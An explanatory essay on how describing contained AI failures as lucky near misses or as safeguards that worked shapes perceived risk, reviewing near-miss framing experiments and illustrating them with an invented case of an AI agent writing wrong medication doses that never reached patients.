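# Describing contained AI failures as close calls or as safeguards that worked: effects on perceived risk, and where exaggeration begins

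## What does it mean to describe an averted failure as vulnerability or as resilience?

Some events stop short of disaster, as when a storm turns away from a city or an AI system makes a dangerous mistake that reaches nobody. Vulnerability framing presents such an event as a disaster that almost happened, stressing how close the harm came or the luck that prevented it. Resilience framing presents it as a disaster that did not happen, stressing that nobody was harmed or that the system coped. Researchers in risk communication have run experiments, mostly about natural hazards, on whether the choice of framing changes how dangerous people think the hazard is. AI developers and the people who write about them face the same choice whenever an AI system misbehaves and causes little harm.

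An invented case shows how little the two accounts need to disagree. A chain of clinics uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to write medication reminders and text them to patients overnight. One night the agent misplaces a decimal point and writes 9,000 reminders with ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner. The messages should go out at 2 a.m., but the phone company's network has failed an hour earlier, so they sit in a queue. At 7 a.m. a pharmacist looks at the queue, sees the mistake and deletes the lot. One newspaper writes:

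> An AI agent wrote 9,000 text messages telling patients to take ten times their prescribed dose of a blood thinner. Only a fault at the phone company kept the messages from going out at 2 a.m., five hours before anyone looked at them.

Another writes:

> A pharmacist caught an error in 9,000 medication reminders that an AI agent had written overnight, and deleted them all. No message reached a patient.

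Every sentence in both accounts is true, but one leaves out the pharmacist and the other leaves out the network fault. A reader of the pharmacist's story would probably conclude that the clinics check their messages, while a reader of the network story would probably conclude that they check them too late.

### Risk and the feeling of risk

Risk in the calculated sense combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. If a fault like the clinics' has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching patients in a given year and would injure 50 of them, the risk is half an injury a year. A fault that is a tenth as likely to reach patients but would injure ten times as many carries the same risk.

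Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge or feel a hazard to be, and it can differ from the calculated statistical risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk at Georgetown University's business school, distinguished "felt" risk from calculated risk. They speculated that the two come from different kinds of thinking, with felt risk based on association and calculated risk on following rules. If that's right, someone could quote the correct odds of a flood and still feel safe at home.

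Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, found that social scientists use "framing" loosely, both for what a speaker stresses (a frame in communication) and for what a listener takes to be important (a frame in thought). A framing effect occurs when the speaker's emphasis affects what the listener takes to be important.

Druckman also distinguished two ways of producing such an effect. In equivalency framing, speakers describe the same fact in different but logically equivalent terms, such as 5% unemployment or 95% employment. In emphasis framing, they stress different relevant considerations, as when one person discusses a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another as a matter of public safety.

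The clinic stories are emphasis framing, since nobody could work out the network fault from the pharmacist's story. People who react differently to the two stories have learned different facts and may be reasoning sensibly from them. There is less reason to judge them harshly than to judge people whose opinion changes when 5% unemployment is restated as 95% employment, because those two figures are equivalent.

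### Near misses and barriers

In everyday speech a near miss is any narrow escape, but framing research uses a stricter definition. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines it as an event with some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster that, by chance, does not. The disaster must have been a real possibility, so a storm that no forecaster expected near a city isn't a near miss, even if the residents feel relieved. Chance must also have prevented it, as when a storm dissipates at the last minute or a bomb fails to detonate, two examples from *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015). The clinics' bad night meets both conditions, because the messages were on course to go out and the network failed for reasons unrelated to doses.

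In an averted failure, a danger arose but caused no harm. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, an article for disaster-risk professionals, wrote that every near miss therefore has "some plasticity in interpretation", meaning that people can take it as evidence either that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. One of Dillon's examples is a house that escapes a mudslide because of where some trees happened to stand. The family inside can conclude that the hillside is dangerous or that the house is safe, and its survival seems to support the second conclusion.

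Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, named these readings by what the observer comes to believe about the system. In a "resilient" near miss, people think that the system can withstand the hazard, and in a "vulnerable" one, they think that it is exposed. In Druckman's terms, these beliefs are frames in thought. When a reporter or a company describes an event as a sign of vulnerability or resilience, that description is a frame in communication, and it doesn't settle what the audience will believe. People also seem to have leanings of their own, and *Close encounters* treats earlier experience as one source of them. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire for measuring a person's general tendency to read near misses one way or the other. The researchers began developing it with 21 candidate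 items and 298 online respondents.

Many near misses are never framed as vulnerability or resilience because nobody mentions them. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, an article for managers, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen contrasted the harrowing escapes that most people have in mind with the much more common small failures in daily business, which cause no immediate harm and often go unremarked. The clinics' night would have been one of these if the pharmacist had cleared the queue and told no one.

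Safety engineers use the word "barrier" for protection that is planned rather than left to chance. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, reviewed how the process and nuclear industries use the word and defined a barrier as anything, physical or not, that is "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". For Sklet, "planned" implies that at least one purpose of the barrier is to reduce the risk. A filter that compares every outgoing dose with the patient's prescription would be a barrier. The phone company's fault had the same effect that night, but it was not a barrier, because nobody installed it to protect patients and nobody can count on it to happen again.

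Prevention makes the hazardous event less likely, as the dose filter does. Control limits how far or how long the event runs, which at the clinics might mean capping the number of messages sent per hour. Mitigation reduces the effects once the event has happened, for instance through a hotline that calls every patient who got a wrong message. Sklet also distinguished barriers from "risk influencing factors", such as the testing of gas detectors, which affect how well a barrier performs but don't themselves stop an accident. A company that answers questions about an AI failure by describing its training courses and safety culture has described influencing factors but hasn't yet named a barrier.

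In other fields, a near miss need not involve luck. Gnoni and Saleh (2017), in *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, noted that there is no generally agreed definition of a near miss and proposed an engineering one. They described an accident as a sequence of increasingly hazardous events, and a near miss as such a sequence that stops close to its end, whatever stopped it. In cybersecurity, the typical near miss is an attack that some defence stopped. van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real (2026), in *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, pointed to the European Union's cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, which counts as near misses both events that someone successfully prevented and events that simply did not materialise.

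When a company says it had "a near miss", a security engineer may take this to mean that a defence worked, but in the framing experiments the term means that no defence did. "Contained incident" is a safer name for the wider class of real-world AI failures that stopped with limited harm or none, and it does not specify what stopped them.

### Four kinds of event

A headline about an AI that "went rogue" could refer to any of four events, and the clinics can provide an example of each.

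- Real but limited harm. Forty messages go out before the network fails, two patients take the tenfold dose, and a hospital treats them for bleeding. This is an accident, though a small one, and "near miss" would be the wrong name for it.
- A disaster avoided by luck. The network fails before any message leaves. Had it held, thousands of patients would have read the wrong dose over breakfast.
- A disaster stopped by a barrier that worked as designed. The network is fine, the dose filter finds 9,000 mismatches and blocks them all, and an alarm wakes the engineer on call.
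- A test finding. Before the clinics buy the agent, its developer tries it out on invented patients, with a messaging service that connects to nothing, and it writes the same wrong doses. No patient could have come to harm. What the result says about real clinics depends on how closely the test resembled one.

Real events can fit more than one of these descriptions. In 2016 thieves tried to take nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment orders. According to van Steen and colleagues, a Deutsche Bank employee noticed "foundation" misspelled as "fandation" and asked about it, which prevented further losses of some $850–870 million. They classify the case as deliberate human intervention, but the bank still lost money, and the employee had an error to notice only because the thieves had made a spelling mistake.

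Layered barriers also complicate the third kind. If the dose filter is the first of four checks, its success is routine. If it is the last, and the other three have already let the messages through, the clinics have one working barrier and three that failed. Van Steen and colleagues therefore call a failure stopped by an automatic defence a "near miss" only when that defence was the final or nearly final one. Someone who reports that "safeguards worked" without saying how many failed is telling the truth but omitting what an engineer would ask about first.

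### How a framing experiment works

To test whether the choice of account matters, researchers write several versions of a short text and randomly assign each of a few hundred people to read one. The texts typically describe an approaching hazard, such as a hurricane, and differ only in what they say about an earlier event. All participants then answer the same questions about how dangerous the hazard is and whether they would evacuate or buy insurance. Random assignment should spread nervous people and people who have lived through hurricanes about evenly across the groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording made the difference.

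Comparing the two framings only with each other doesn't show which one changed people's caution. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of people who read a vulnerability account would evacuate before a coming hurricane, compared with 40% of those who read a resilience account. The vulnerability account may have alarmed people, the resilience account may have reassured them, or both. A third group that reads about the coming hurricane but not about any earlier event would separate these effects. If 40% of this no-information group would evacuate, the vulnerability account made people more cautious and the resilience account had no effect. If 60% would, the resilience account made people less cautious and the vulnerability account had no effect. Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 experiment used this design, with one group reading about an earlier near miss that left no damage, another about one with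 conspicuous bad consequences, and a third about none.

The no-information group provides a baseline, but people who know nothing of a hazard's history may be far too calm or far too frightened about it. This kind of experiment therefore measures how much a text changes their view of the risk, but can't show whether it makes that view more accurate. Researchers can partly address this by stating the odds in the scenario. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) varied the stated probability of hurricane damage to examine the effect of near-miss information at different levels of calculated risk. For AI, nobody can state such a probability with much confidence.

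### Who has to choose

Any short description of a contained incident emphasizes some facts over others. An advocate of stricter AI rules may hope that a close call will serve as a warning, and needs to know whether hearing about one raises concern or reassures people because no harm occurred. A journalist has a headline and perhaps two paragraphs, and often writes them on the day the news breaks, when it may not yet be clear whether luck or a barrier stopped the failure.

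Developers are in a different position because they usually hold the logs that would show whether a safeguard stopped the failure. They also have a reason to prefer the conclusion that one did. Van Steen and colleagues report an argument from cybersecurity that near misses should be easier to disclose than breaches, because at least one control has worked and the victim has less to fear for its reputation. This is a good argument for openness, but it also means that a company whose AI agent was stopped by a broken phone network has something to gain from finding a control to credit.

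## What did the experiments behind the distinction find?

Companies with a reputation to protect aren't the only ones who treat a lucky escape as a success. For their 2008 paper, Dillon and Tinsley asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager. Each read that the manager's decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose mission failed.

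That pattern is hard to defend if the ratings were meant to measure the quality of the manager's decisions, since the near-miss manager had relied on luck. Dillon and Tinsley thought it deprived both the manager and the organisation of a chance to learn. If a lucky mission is rated the same as a sound one, people have little reason to examine what nearly went wrong.

Rating someone else's decisions is different from taking a risk yourself, so the same paper included a second set of studies in which participants made choices. Screenshots in the *Electronic Companion* to Dillon and Tinsley (2008) show a page for entering each day's operations, estimates of wheel damage and an explanation of what students would earn. In one experiment, both groups saw the same failure data, but one group's text ended with an extra paragraph of near-miss information. People with near-miss information were drawn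 to a riskier option, which Dillon and Tinsley attributed to their perceiving less risk.

The near-miss effect is that people who hear about a harmless near miss take fewer precautions than people who hear about none. That experiment tested the effect of hearing this extra information, not of describing the same near miss in two ways. The team distinguished between vulnerability and resilience only in later work.

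### Flood insurance and evacuation

In 2011 Dillon and colleagues studied householders instead of managers. In the first of two studies, participants decided whether to buy flood insurance, and those with information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy it. A press release on Newswise added that they chose less cover and, in some cases, none at all. The result held for the general public and for people with an interest in risk and natural disasters, whom the press release described as experts. Along with the ratings by NASA staff, this is a reason to doubt that working with risk protects people from the near-miss effect.

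The second study asked whether people would evacuate before a hurricane, and the researchers varied the probability that the storm would do damage. Near-miss information about an earlier storm still had a strong effect, so people given the same odds tended to decide differently depending on what they had read about that storm.

Dillon and colleagues called the lower perception of risk inappropriate "from a normative perspective", meaning by the standard of how people should reason. In their scenarios, luck had averted the earlier damage, and people seemed to mistake that luck for a sign of resilience. But a house is no stronger because a hurricane happened to turn away last year. Their judgement depends on the escape having been luck, which an experimenter can stipulate but a householder usually has to guess.

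The press release described people who "had experienced" a near miss, but the studies gave people information about one. Reading a paragraph is a much weaker experience than living through a storm, so a real escape could have a larger effect or the opposite one. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants who declined insurance didn't risk an uninsured loss.

Having participants only read about a storm does have one advantage, because it separates the effect of a near miss from the trouble of having prepared for it. When the security writer Schneier (2015) reprinted the abstract of the team's next paper in a blog post, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, several readers suggested a simpler explanation: people who evacuate for a storm that then misses them remember the expense and trouble and don't want to repeat it. That may well happen, but participants became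 less cautious even when they had only read about an earlier storm. The readers were describing something closer to a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to warnings after earlier ones came to nothing. Dow and Cutter, whose fieldwork on two 1996 hurricanes was a starting point for Dillon's research, looked for that effect in South Carolina and did not find it.

### Three settings for the same idea

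The 2012 paper by Tinsley and colleagues introduced the idea that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who see it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counters this tendency.

The researchers tested this in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. Their participants had varying levels of real expertise with hazards, and the researchers described the pattern as robust throughout. The range of settings is useful because a householder who stays put mostly endangers the people in the house, while someone running an oil rig makes decisions that affect a crew and a coastline. An effect found only in the evacuation scenario might have come from something particular to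 homes, such as reluctance to leave possessions behind.

All three settings still involve physical hazards that most adults can picture and that other people have suffered many times. The experiments show that the effect can carry over from a house to a ship, but a ship is more like a house than software is.

In 2014, Dillon and colleagues examined how people come to define an event as a resilient or a vulnerable near miss, and how that definition affects their perception of risk and their preparedness. In their abstract, they call earlier experience of a hazard "a mixed blessing" because it can prompt people to protect themselves or give them an unwarranted sense of safety.

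This question is harder to settle by experiment, because researchers can randomly assign people to read about damage but not to feel vulnerable afterward. People who were already anxious about storms may be quicker both to see an escape as a close call and to stock up on water and batteries. Their interpretation would then correlate with their preparedness without fully causing it. For someone writing about an averted failure, the firmer evidence comes from experiments that changed the text.

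### What the vulnerable version told people

The team's descriptions of the materials suggest that the vulnerable and resilient groups read different information, rather than the same facts framed differently. When a near miss highlights the harm that the event could have caused, Dillon wrote, "it adds information that counteracts the basic resilient near-miss effect". In the 2015 experiment, too, only one of the two near-miss texts mentioned conspicuous bad consequences. Dillon and Tinsley described the reassuring kind of near miss as one that people escape without obvious signs of damage.

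In one invented account of a storm last autumn, the hurricane weakened before landfall and your house was untouched. A second account adds that a tree came down across the street and crushed an empty car. This detail is relevant because it shows that the storm was strong enough to bring down trees on your street, and that the car was empty only by luck. Someone who becomes more cautious after the second account is responding to evidence.

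In the previous section's example of the clinics' medication reminders, changing "no message reached a patient" to "9,000 patients almost received the wrong dose" would change little except the emphasis. Adding that the same agent had sent a wrong dose to one patient in another town, who ended up in hospital, would be closer to what the hurricane participants seem to have read. The experiments are better evidence about the effect of adding a fact like this than about the effect of changing the emphasis.

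Dillon's account also conflates harm that nearly happened with harm that did happen to somebody else. It refers both to highlighting harm that an event "almost" caused and to how "the presence of harm creates associations with vulnerability". An event that harmed somebody else is no longer a completely harmless near miss. If visible damage causes most of the effect, stressing how close a harmless event came to causing harm could have less effect than the experiments suggest.

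The resilient condition also needs careful reading, because in these experiments chance averts the disaster in every near miss. The resilient and vulnerable conditions differ in whether people notice the luck, so a resilient near miss is a lucky escape that looks like strength because nothing broke. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman used the words in a natural but slightly different sense in a column for safety professionals, describing resilient near misses as those where "you did a good job of preventing the accident" and vulnerable ones as those where dumb luck prevented it.

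Feeling reassured after a hurricane happens to weaken is a mistake, because the weakening was luck. Reassurance after a filter blocks 9,000 wrong doses may be partly justified, because the filter will still be there tomorrow. The experiments showed that people take comfort from lucky escapes, but not that they take too much comfort from safeguards that worked.

### More caution than before, or only less complacency?

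Sandman (2014) read the research as showing that resilient near misses reduce precautions substantially, while people told of a vulnerable near miss take precautions about as often as people told of no near miss. Vulnerable near misses, Sandman wrote, "don't help either". On that reading, a campaigner who wants the public to take a hazard more seriously would not make people more careful by telling them the vulnerable version of a close call than by telling them nothing.

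Sandman gave no figures, and the abstract by Tinsley and colleagues is somewhat ambiguous. It says that seeing a near miss as a disaster that almost happened will "counter" the near-miss effect and "encourage more mitigation". Countering an effect means cancelling it, which fits Sandman's reading. But "more mitigation" could mean more than people with no information undertake, or only more than people who took the near miss as reassuring. The paper's title, which refers to near misses that "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions, also hints that the effect can go in either direction.

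In the 2015 hurricane experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to take protective measures than people given no information or people who read about negative consequences. Dillon's article for disaster professionals says that people with vulnerable information are more likely to act than people with resilient information. Neither account says that the vulnerable group was more cautious than the group told nothing, a result campaigners would hope for and researchers would have had every reason to mention.

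So Sandman's reading is the better supported one, though "don't help" is a little stronger than the evidence allows, because an experiment can detect a large fall in caution and still miss a modest rise. For example, in an invented experiment with 100 people in each group, 50 of the no-information group would evacuate, 30 of the resilient group and 58 of the vulnerable group. If the texts made no difference, chance would produce a gap of at least 20 points only about four times in a thousand, but a gap of at least 8 points about one time in four. A researcher would report that the resilient group was less cautious and that the vulnerable group did not differ significantly from the baseline, even though the true effect might be a gain of 8 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain of that size, the experiment would need about 600 people in each group.

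The baseline also limits how large an effect the experiments can show. People in a no-information group are reading about an approaching hurricane, so they may already be quite worried. If most of them would evacuate anyway, an alarming story about last year's storm can't raise the evacuation rate much. The same kind of story might have more effect with a hazard that people have hardly thought about, but the experiments didn't test this because they used hazards whose danger is familiar.

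Sandman made one exception, for near misses that are vivid and frightening. The example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a great deal went wrong but, in Sandman's account, very little radiation escaped and nobody died. The nuclear industry took this as proof that the technology was safe, but the public saw a serious accident. The exception is plausible, and Sandman had worked on the crisis, but the evidence is one remembered case with no comparison group. The plant was also badly damaged, so the public had visible harm to react to.

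The effect of a campaigner's story depends a good deal on what the audience already knows. People who have heard that a storm passed and nobody was hurt have probably become less cautious, and information about vulnerability should bring them back to roughly where they started. People who have heard nothing may not become much more cautious after the alarming version, and some of them will be reassured however the campaigner tells it. Dillon noted that nobody had worked out which experience has more influence when some members of a group have had resilient near misses, others have had vulnerable ones, and they compare notes. Each person in the experiments read one version alone, whereas in most public controversies people hear both.

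### Why would a harmless escape make people feel safer?

A near miss could reassure people by making the harm seem less likely or less severe. Dillon favoured severity, writing that the team believed people's "perception of danger or the consequences" drives their behaviour. On this account, people who remember a hurricane that did no damage expect the next one to be mild too, while still accepting the forecaster's odds.

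Researchers can't confirm this from evacuation decisions alone. Suppose leaving home for a few days costs $500, a hurricane has a 10% chance of hitting your house, and you value the harm of being inside when it hits at $10,000. The expected harm of staying is $1,000, so it makes sense to leave. If a near miss leads you to think of the harm as $4,000, the expected harm falls to $400 and you stay. You would also stay if the near miss instead led you to think the chance was 4%, with the harm still at $10,000, because the expected harm would again be $400. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to ask people separately how likely they think the damage is and how bad they think it would be.

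In their 2008 studies, Dillon and Tinsley considered several other explanations for the riskier choices, including Bayesian updating, in which people revise a probability as new evidence comes in. Updating could make the near-miss effect reasonable. If your belief that a storm has a 30% chance of damaging your house rests on the equivalent of ten past storms, three of which did damage, then three more storms that do no damage should lower your estimate to 3 in 13, or about 23%. You would then have some reason to buy less insurance.

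Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people perceived less risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. This counts against updating as the whole explanation, because updating works by lowering that estimate. The 2011 hurricane study is also evidence against it, because near-miss information had a strong effect even though the scenario stated the odds. One earlier escape should change stated odds by almost nothing. For example, a 30% forecast based on 1,000 storms, 300 of them damaging, barely changes when three more storms pass harmlessly.

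The participants can still be defended. A householder can accept that 30% of houses in the area will suffer damage and also think that last year's escape shows something about their own house, such as a sheltered position. The scenarios attributed the escape to chance, but participants may not have believed this. If so, they would have lowered the probability for their own house but not the official one, and a question about the official figure would have missed the change.

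Even if perceived probability really did stay the same, perceived consequences didn't necessarily fall. Something else might have changed, and the team has proposed more than one explanation. In 2008, it proposed a change in felt risk, which comes from associative thinking. In the 2011 press release, Dillon suggested that good outcomes may come to seem "more of a sure thing" to people who have had a near miss, which sounds like a change in how likely a good outcome seems. The team later proposed the explanation based on consequences. All three may be partly true, and a vague sense that things will be fine could affect people's answers about both likelihood and severity.

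The 2015 experiments tested a different explanation, that near misses change something general about the person. Dillon and Tinsley measured participants' general optimism and their risk propensity, meaning their general willingness to take risks. Risk propensity was stable across the conditions, which suggests that near-miss stories don't raise it. Optimism did vary with the type of near miss participants read about, and Dillon and Tinsley reported that it mediated the effect on protective decisions. People whose near miss left no obvious signs of damage felt more optimistic and took less protective action.

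Saying that optimism "mediates" the effect means that the information works at least partly through optimism. Researchers usually support this claim by showing that the information changes optimism, that more optimistic people take fewer precautions, and that the information has less effect on precautions once differences in optimism are accounted for. Random assignment supports the claim that the information changes optimism, because the experimenters chose who read which text. The evidence that optimism reduces precautions is weaker, because they did not assign anyone to be optimistic. Feeling that the coming storm is nothing much may lead a person both to report more optimism and to decline to evacuate. It's also a little odd that a short text about a hurricane should shift general optimism, which psychologists usually treat as a lasting trait, so the questions may have picked up a passing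 mood.

Optimism also fits awkwardly with the idea that people change their view of the consequences but not of the likelihood, because optimism is mostly a belief that things are likely to turn out well. The data give decent support to the claim that people's feeling of danger falls more than the odds they would quote. The narrower claim, that they come to picture a less severe disaster, is still a hypothesis.

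If the hypothesis is right, repeating the odds won't have much effect on people who were reassured by a harmless escape. Dillon argued that facts about costs and probabilities may not be enough to make people act, and that the accompanying narrative can change how they react. The second of the 2015 experiments tested whether messages about the hazard's risk could offset the influence of near misses. Dillon later wrote that people who have had a resilient near miss "might" also need information about possible harm.

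### When the hazard is a bomb

The team also studied terrorism, where an attack can fail because a detonator does. *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* drew on the subject, and *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (2014) was devoted to it. A related project, by Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman, in *Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, found that participants largely discounted a near-miss attack. They also discounted how it could have caused casualties if not for luck. (Dillon-Merrill is the same Robin Dillon.)

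Participants gave little weight to a failed bomb, even though somebody had tried to kill people and might try again. This suggests that near misses can reassure people even when the threat isn't familiar or impersonal, as storms are. It also suggests that people easily overlook luck, even when an event could obviously have killed someone. A writer who mentions only in passing that the detonator happened to fail can't count on readers to realize that the attack could easily have succeeded.

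The same project tested adding a "risk inoculation message" to news of an attack. People who got only the news were more likely to put off going to a public event over the following days than people who also got the message, and less likely to report a strong sense that they could cope (self-efficacy). The researchers believed the message prompted more analytical thinking, and said they were still testing this.

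Here the extra information made people less likely to change their plans, whereas in the hurricane experiments, information about damage made people more likely to protect themselves. Whether more caution is better depends on the situation. Staying away from a concert because of an attack in another city may be an overreaction, but staying in a beach house during a hurricane may be fatal.

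## Do other studies agree, and is it closeness or luck that matters?

Nearly all the evidence in the previous section came from one group of collaborators, and none of their participants read about an accident that a safeguard had stopped. Applying their work to AI failures requires comparing accidents avoided by luck with accidents stopped by safeguards, because both happen in real failures.

Cui, Rosoff and John (2018), in *Public Response to a Near‐Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario*, ran an experiment that compared accidents halted by a safeguard with accidents halted by luck. They described a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a nuclear reactor loses the fluid that carries heat away from its fuel. The accident began with a software failure, a cyberattack by terrorists or an earthquake. A fail-safe system, an individual expert or a coincidence halted it in time. Afterwards the risk of a radiation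 leak was either settled or still uncertain. Each of the 773 respondents read one of the 18 versions (3 × 3 × 2), or about 43 people per version. The researchers measured people's feelings, how much risk they perceived and whether they intended to keep away, over three phases of the accident.

This is the near-miss experiment that most resembles an AI incident. An engineered system goes wrong, in some versions because of its software, and the three ways of stopping it correspond to a barrier, an alert employee and the clinics' broken phone network.

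People had more negative feelings, perceived more risk and were more inclined to keep away when the accident had an outside cause, such as the earthquake, than when it had an internal one, such as the software failure. Uncertainty about a later leak had the same three effects, which is reasonable, since an accident that may still release radiation is worse than one that won't. The effect of the cause is harder to defend, because an earthquake is poor evidence about how well engineers designed a plant, whereas a software fault may be present in every plant that runs the same program. Perhaps people assume that someone can fix the software. When an AI agent misplaces a decimal point, the cause is internal, the kind that alarmed these respondents less.

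### Does it matter that luck stopped it?

The abstract doesn't report whether people reacted differently depending on what halted the accident, but that doesn't mean it made no difference. About 258 people read about each way of halting it, which gave the experiment roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a fairly small difference (a quarter of a standard deviation) between any two groups. If luck had alarmed people much more than the fail-safe system did, the researchers would probably have mentioned it. But researchers also leave complicated results out of abstracts, and luck might have alarmed people only when, for example, an earthquake caused the accident.

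The advice to stress luck assumes that people will think a hazard more dangerous if they learn that a coincidence, rather than a fail-safe system, stopped an accident. A careful engineer would reason this way, but other readers may not, since participants in the study of a failed terrorist attack largely discounted the role of luck. The advice is sensible, but the experiment best placed to support it hasn't clearly done so. The reported results better support being clear about what started a failure and whether it is really over.

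Two features of the experiment limit what it could show about luck. Every version described an accident, so there was no comparison group that received no information. Like the hurricane experiments, it also changed the facts rather than the emphasis, since a fail-safe system and a coincidence are different events.

Cui and colleagues also found that people's reactions were highly stable from one phase to the next, meaning that those who were more frightened than others early on tended to remain so. News of what stopped an accident has to come after news that it began, so if people's first reaction mostly settles their later one, a detail about luck may arrive too late to do much. But reactions could also be stable because some people are more anxious than others at every stage. And everybody could have calmed down by the same amount without changing the ranking.

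### What makes an outcome close

Luck and closeness often go together, as they did on the clinics' bad night, but either can occur alone. Suppose the phone company had cut off the clinics' account a month earlier over a billing mistake. Luck would have prevented the harm, but patients would not have come close to reading the wrong dose. Now suppose a dose filter had blocked the messages one second before they went out. Patients would have come very close, at least in terms of time, without any luck involved.

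Kahneman and Varey (2008, first published in 1990), in *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, studied claims of the form "X almost happened", which they called close counterfactuals. "If the network had held, patients would have read the wrong dose" describes an alternative night, whereas "Patients almost read the wrong dose" means that events on the actual night came close to turning out differently. A reporter who writes "almost" is therefore making a factual claim, which can be wrong.

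Kahneman and Varey distinguished two probabilities, disposition and propensity, which Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016) explain in *Understanding “almost”* with a penalty kick. The disposition is the probability before the episode starts, so a reliable penalty taker has a strong disposition to score. The propensity is the probability as the episode unfolds, so even the best player has a propensity to miss once the ball is heading for the post. Kahneman and Varey argued that people judge whether something almost happened mainly by propensity.

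At 1:59 a.m. on a night when the network is working, 9,000 wrong messages in a queue have a very high propensity to reach patients. The disposition is the chance, before anyone knew about the decimal point, that a night like this would happen at all, and it might be tiny. So "patients almost read the wrong dose" and "this was extremely unlikely" could both be true. Someone deciding whether to keep using the agent needs to know the disposition, but "almost" mostly conveys the propensity.

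Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum tested what people mean by "almost". In their first experiment, 40 people looked at eight pictures of a boy throwing a ball towards a target area and rated how much they agreed that the ball "almost reached" it, on a scale from −50 to 50. The throws varied in length, and some pictures had a wall in front of the target. People agreed less when there was a wall, even when the ball had stopped at the same spot.

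The wall lowered the ratings a lot for low throws that rolled along the ground, which would have needed far more force to clear it. It mattered less for high throws that dropped just short, because a little more force would have carried the ball over. The researchers calculated the smallest extra push that would have got each ball into the target, and this predicted the average ratings better (correlation 0.94) than the distance between ball and target did (0.82). Both correlations are rough because there were only eight pictures, so the pattern for the wall is more informative.

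A wall resembles what safety engineers call a barrier. If people think about AI failures as they think about thrown balls, "almost" is misleading when a strong safeguard stopped the failure, however late. The word would fit if a slightly different error would have got past the safeguard. For example, a dose filter that blocks anything above twice the prescription easily stops a tenfold mistake. A filter that blocks only mistakes of tenfold or more barely stops it, because a ninefold mistake would get through. So a safeguard that worked can also be a close call, and a writer can check by asking how much would have had to change for the error to get through.

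People also seem readier to say that something almost happened when they hadn't expected it, although the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, a line of text about whether the boy normally hit the target made no difference. In the third, another 40 people saw a darts player's practice throws and one final throw, then rated the final throw on a scale from −50 ("missed the center region") to 50 ("almost hit the center region"). Closeness had the larger effect, with an average of about 20 for near throws and −24 for distant ones. The player's record also mattered, with an average of about 8 after bad practice and −12 after good practice. Even for a distant throw, 15 of the 40 leaned towards "almost" after bad practice, compared with 5 after good practice.

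If this applies to disasters, the same narrow escape could sound like "almost" to someone who had thought the system safe, and like "not this time" to someone who had predicted trouble for years. But extending it from darts to disasters is a guess, because hitting a dartboard is a success and nobody fears it.

### From closeness to probability

People also tend to judge that a disaster was likely when it seems to have come close to happening, a shortcut known as the proximity heuristic. In experiments on accidents, this led participants to overestimate the chance of death, and they sometimes put that chance higher after a near-accident than after an actual accident. They also thought near-accidents predicted future disasters at least as well as real accidents, though near-accidents are less serious and more common.

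This looks like the opposite of the near-miss effect, but both could hold if they depend on different features of the story. Closeness may raise the sense of danger while the absence of damage lowers it. The balance would then depend on how easily people can picture the harm, which is easier with a car that skids to a halt at the edge of a cliff than with a hurricane that weakens overnight and leaves a house undamaged. No single experiment described here varied both, so this remains a plausible reading of two separate lines of work.

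Teigen and Kanten (2015), in *A magnitude effect in judgments of subjective closeness*, found that people describe a highly severe event as closer than a less severe one, whether in space, time, social distance or how nearly it happened. A fault that could have killed patients may therefore sound like a narrower escape than an identical fault that could have sent them the wrong opening hours.

That matters because the calculated risk already includes severity. Suppose a fault has a 1% chance of reaching patients and would injure 100 of them, so the expected harm is one injury. If the thought of 100 injured people makes the escape feel closer to someone, and that feeling raises their estimate of the chance to 2%, their expected harm doubles to two injuries because they have counted severity twice. Dwelling on how bad the outcome would have been can therefore change how likely people think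 it was, even if the writer says nothing about likelihood.

### When disaster hits the house next door

Closeness can also be tested by watching what people choose after disasters at different distances. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) pooled seven experiments in which 841 undergraduates in Sydney and Colchester played a computer game. The map showed three villages, and in each of 400 rounds a player chose a house to live in and earned points. One village was safe. In the second, a disaster struck in 1 round in 100 and hit about 90% of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck in 1 round in 10 and hit about 9%. Each house in the two dangerous villages therefore faced the same risk, 0.9% a round (0.01 × 0.90 = 0.10 × 0.09), and a panel displayed the odds throughout.

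The researchers measured people's reactions by whether they moved to another house, which meant giving up a few game points. When a disaster hit the player's own house, the proportion of players moving rose by 53 percentage points in the village with rare, large disasters and by 45 in the one with frequent, small disasters. When it hit neighbours but missed the player's house, the proportion rose by 14 and 8 percentage points, respectively. When it struck a different village, there was no reliable change.

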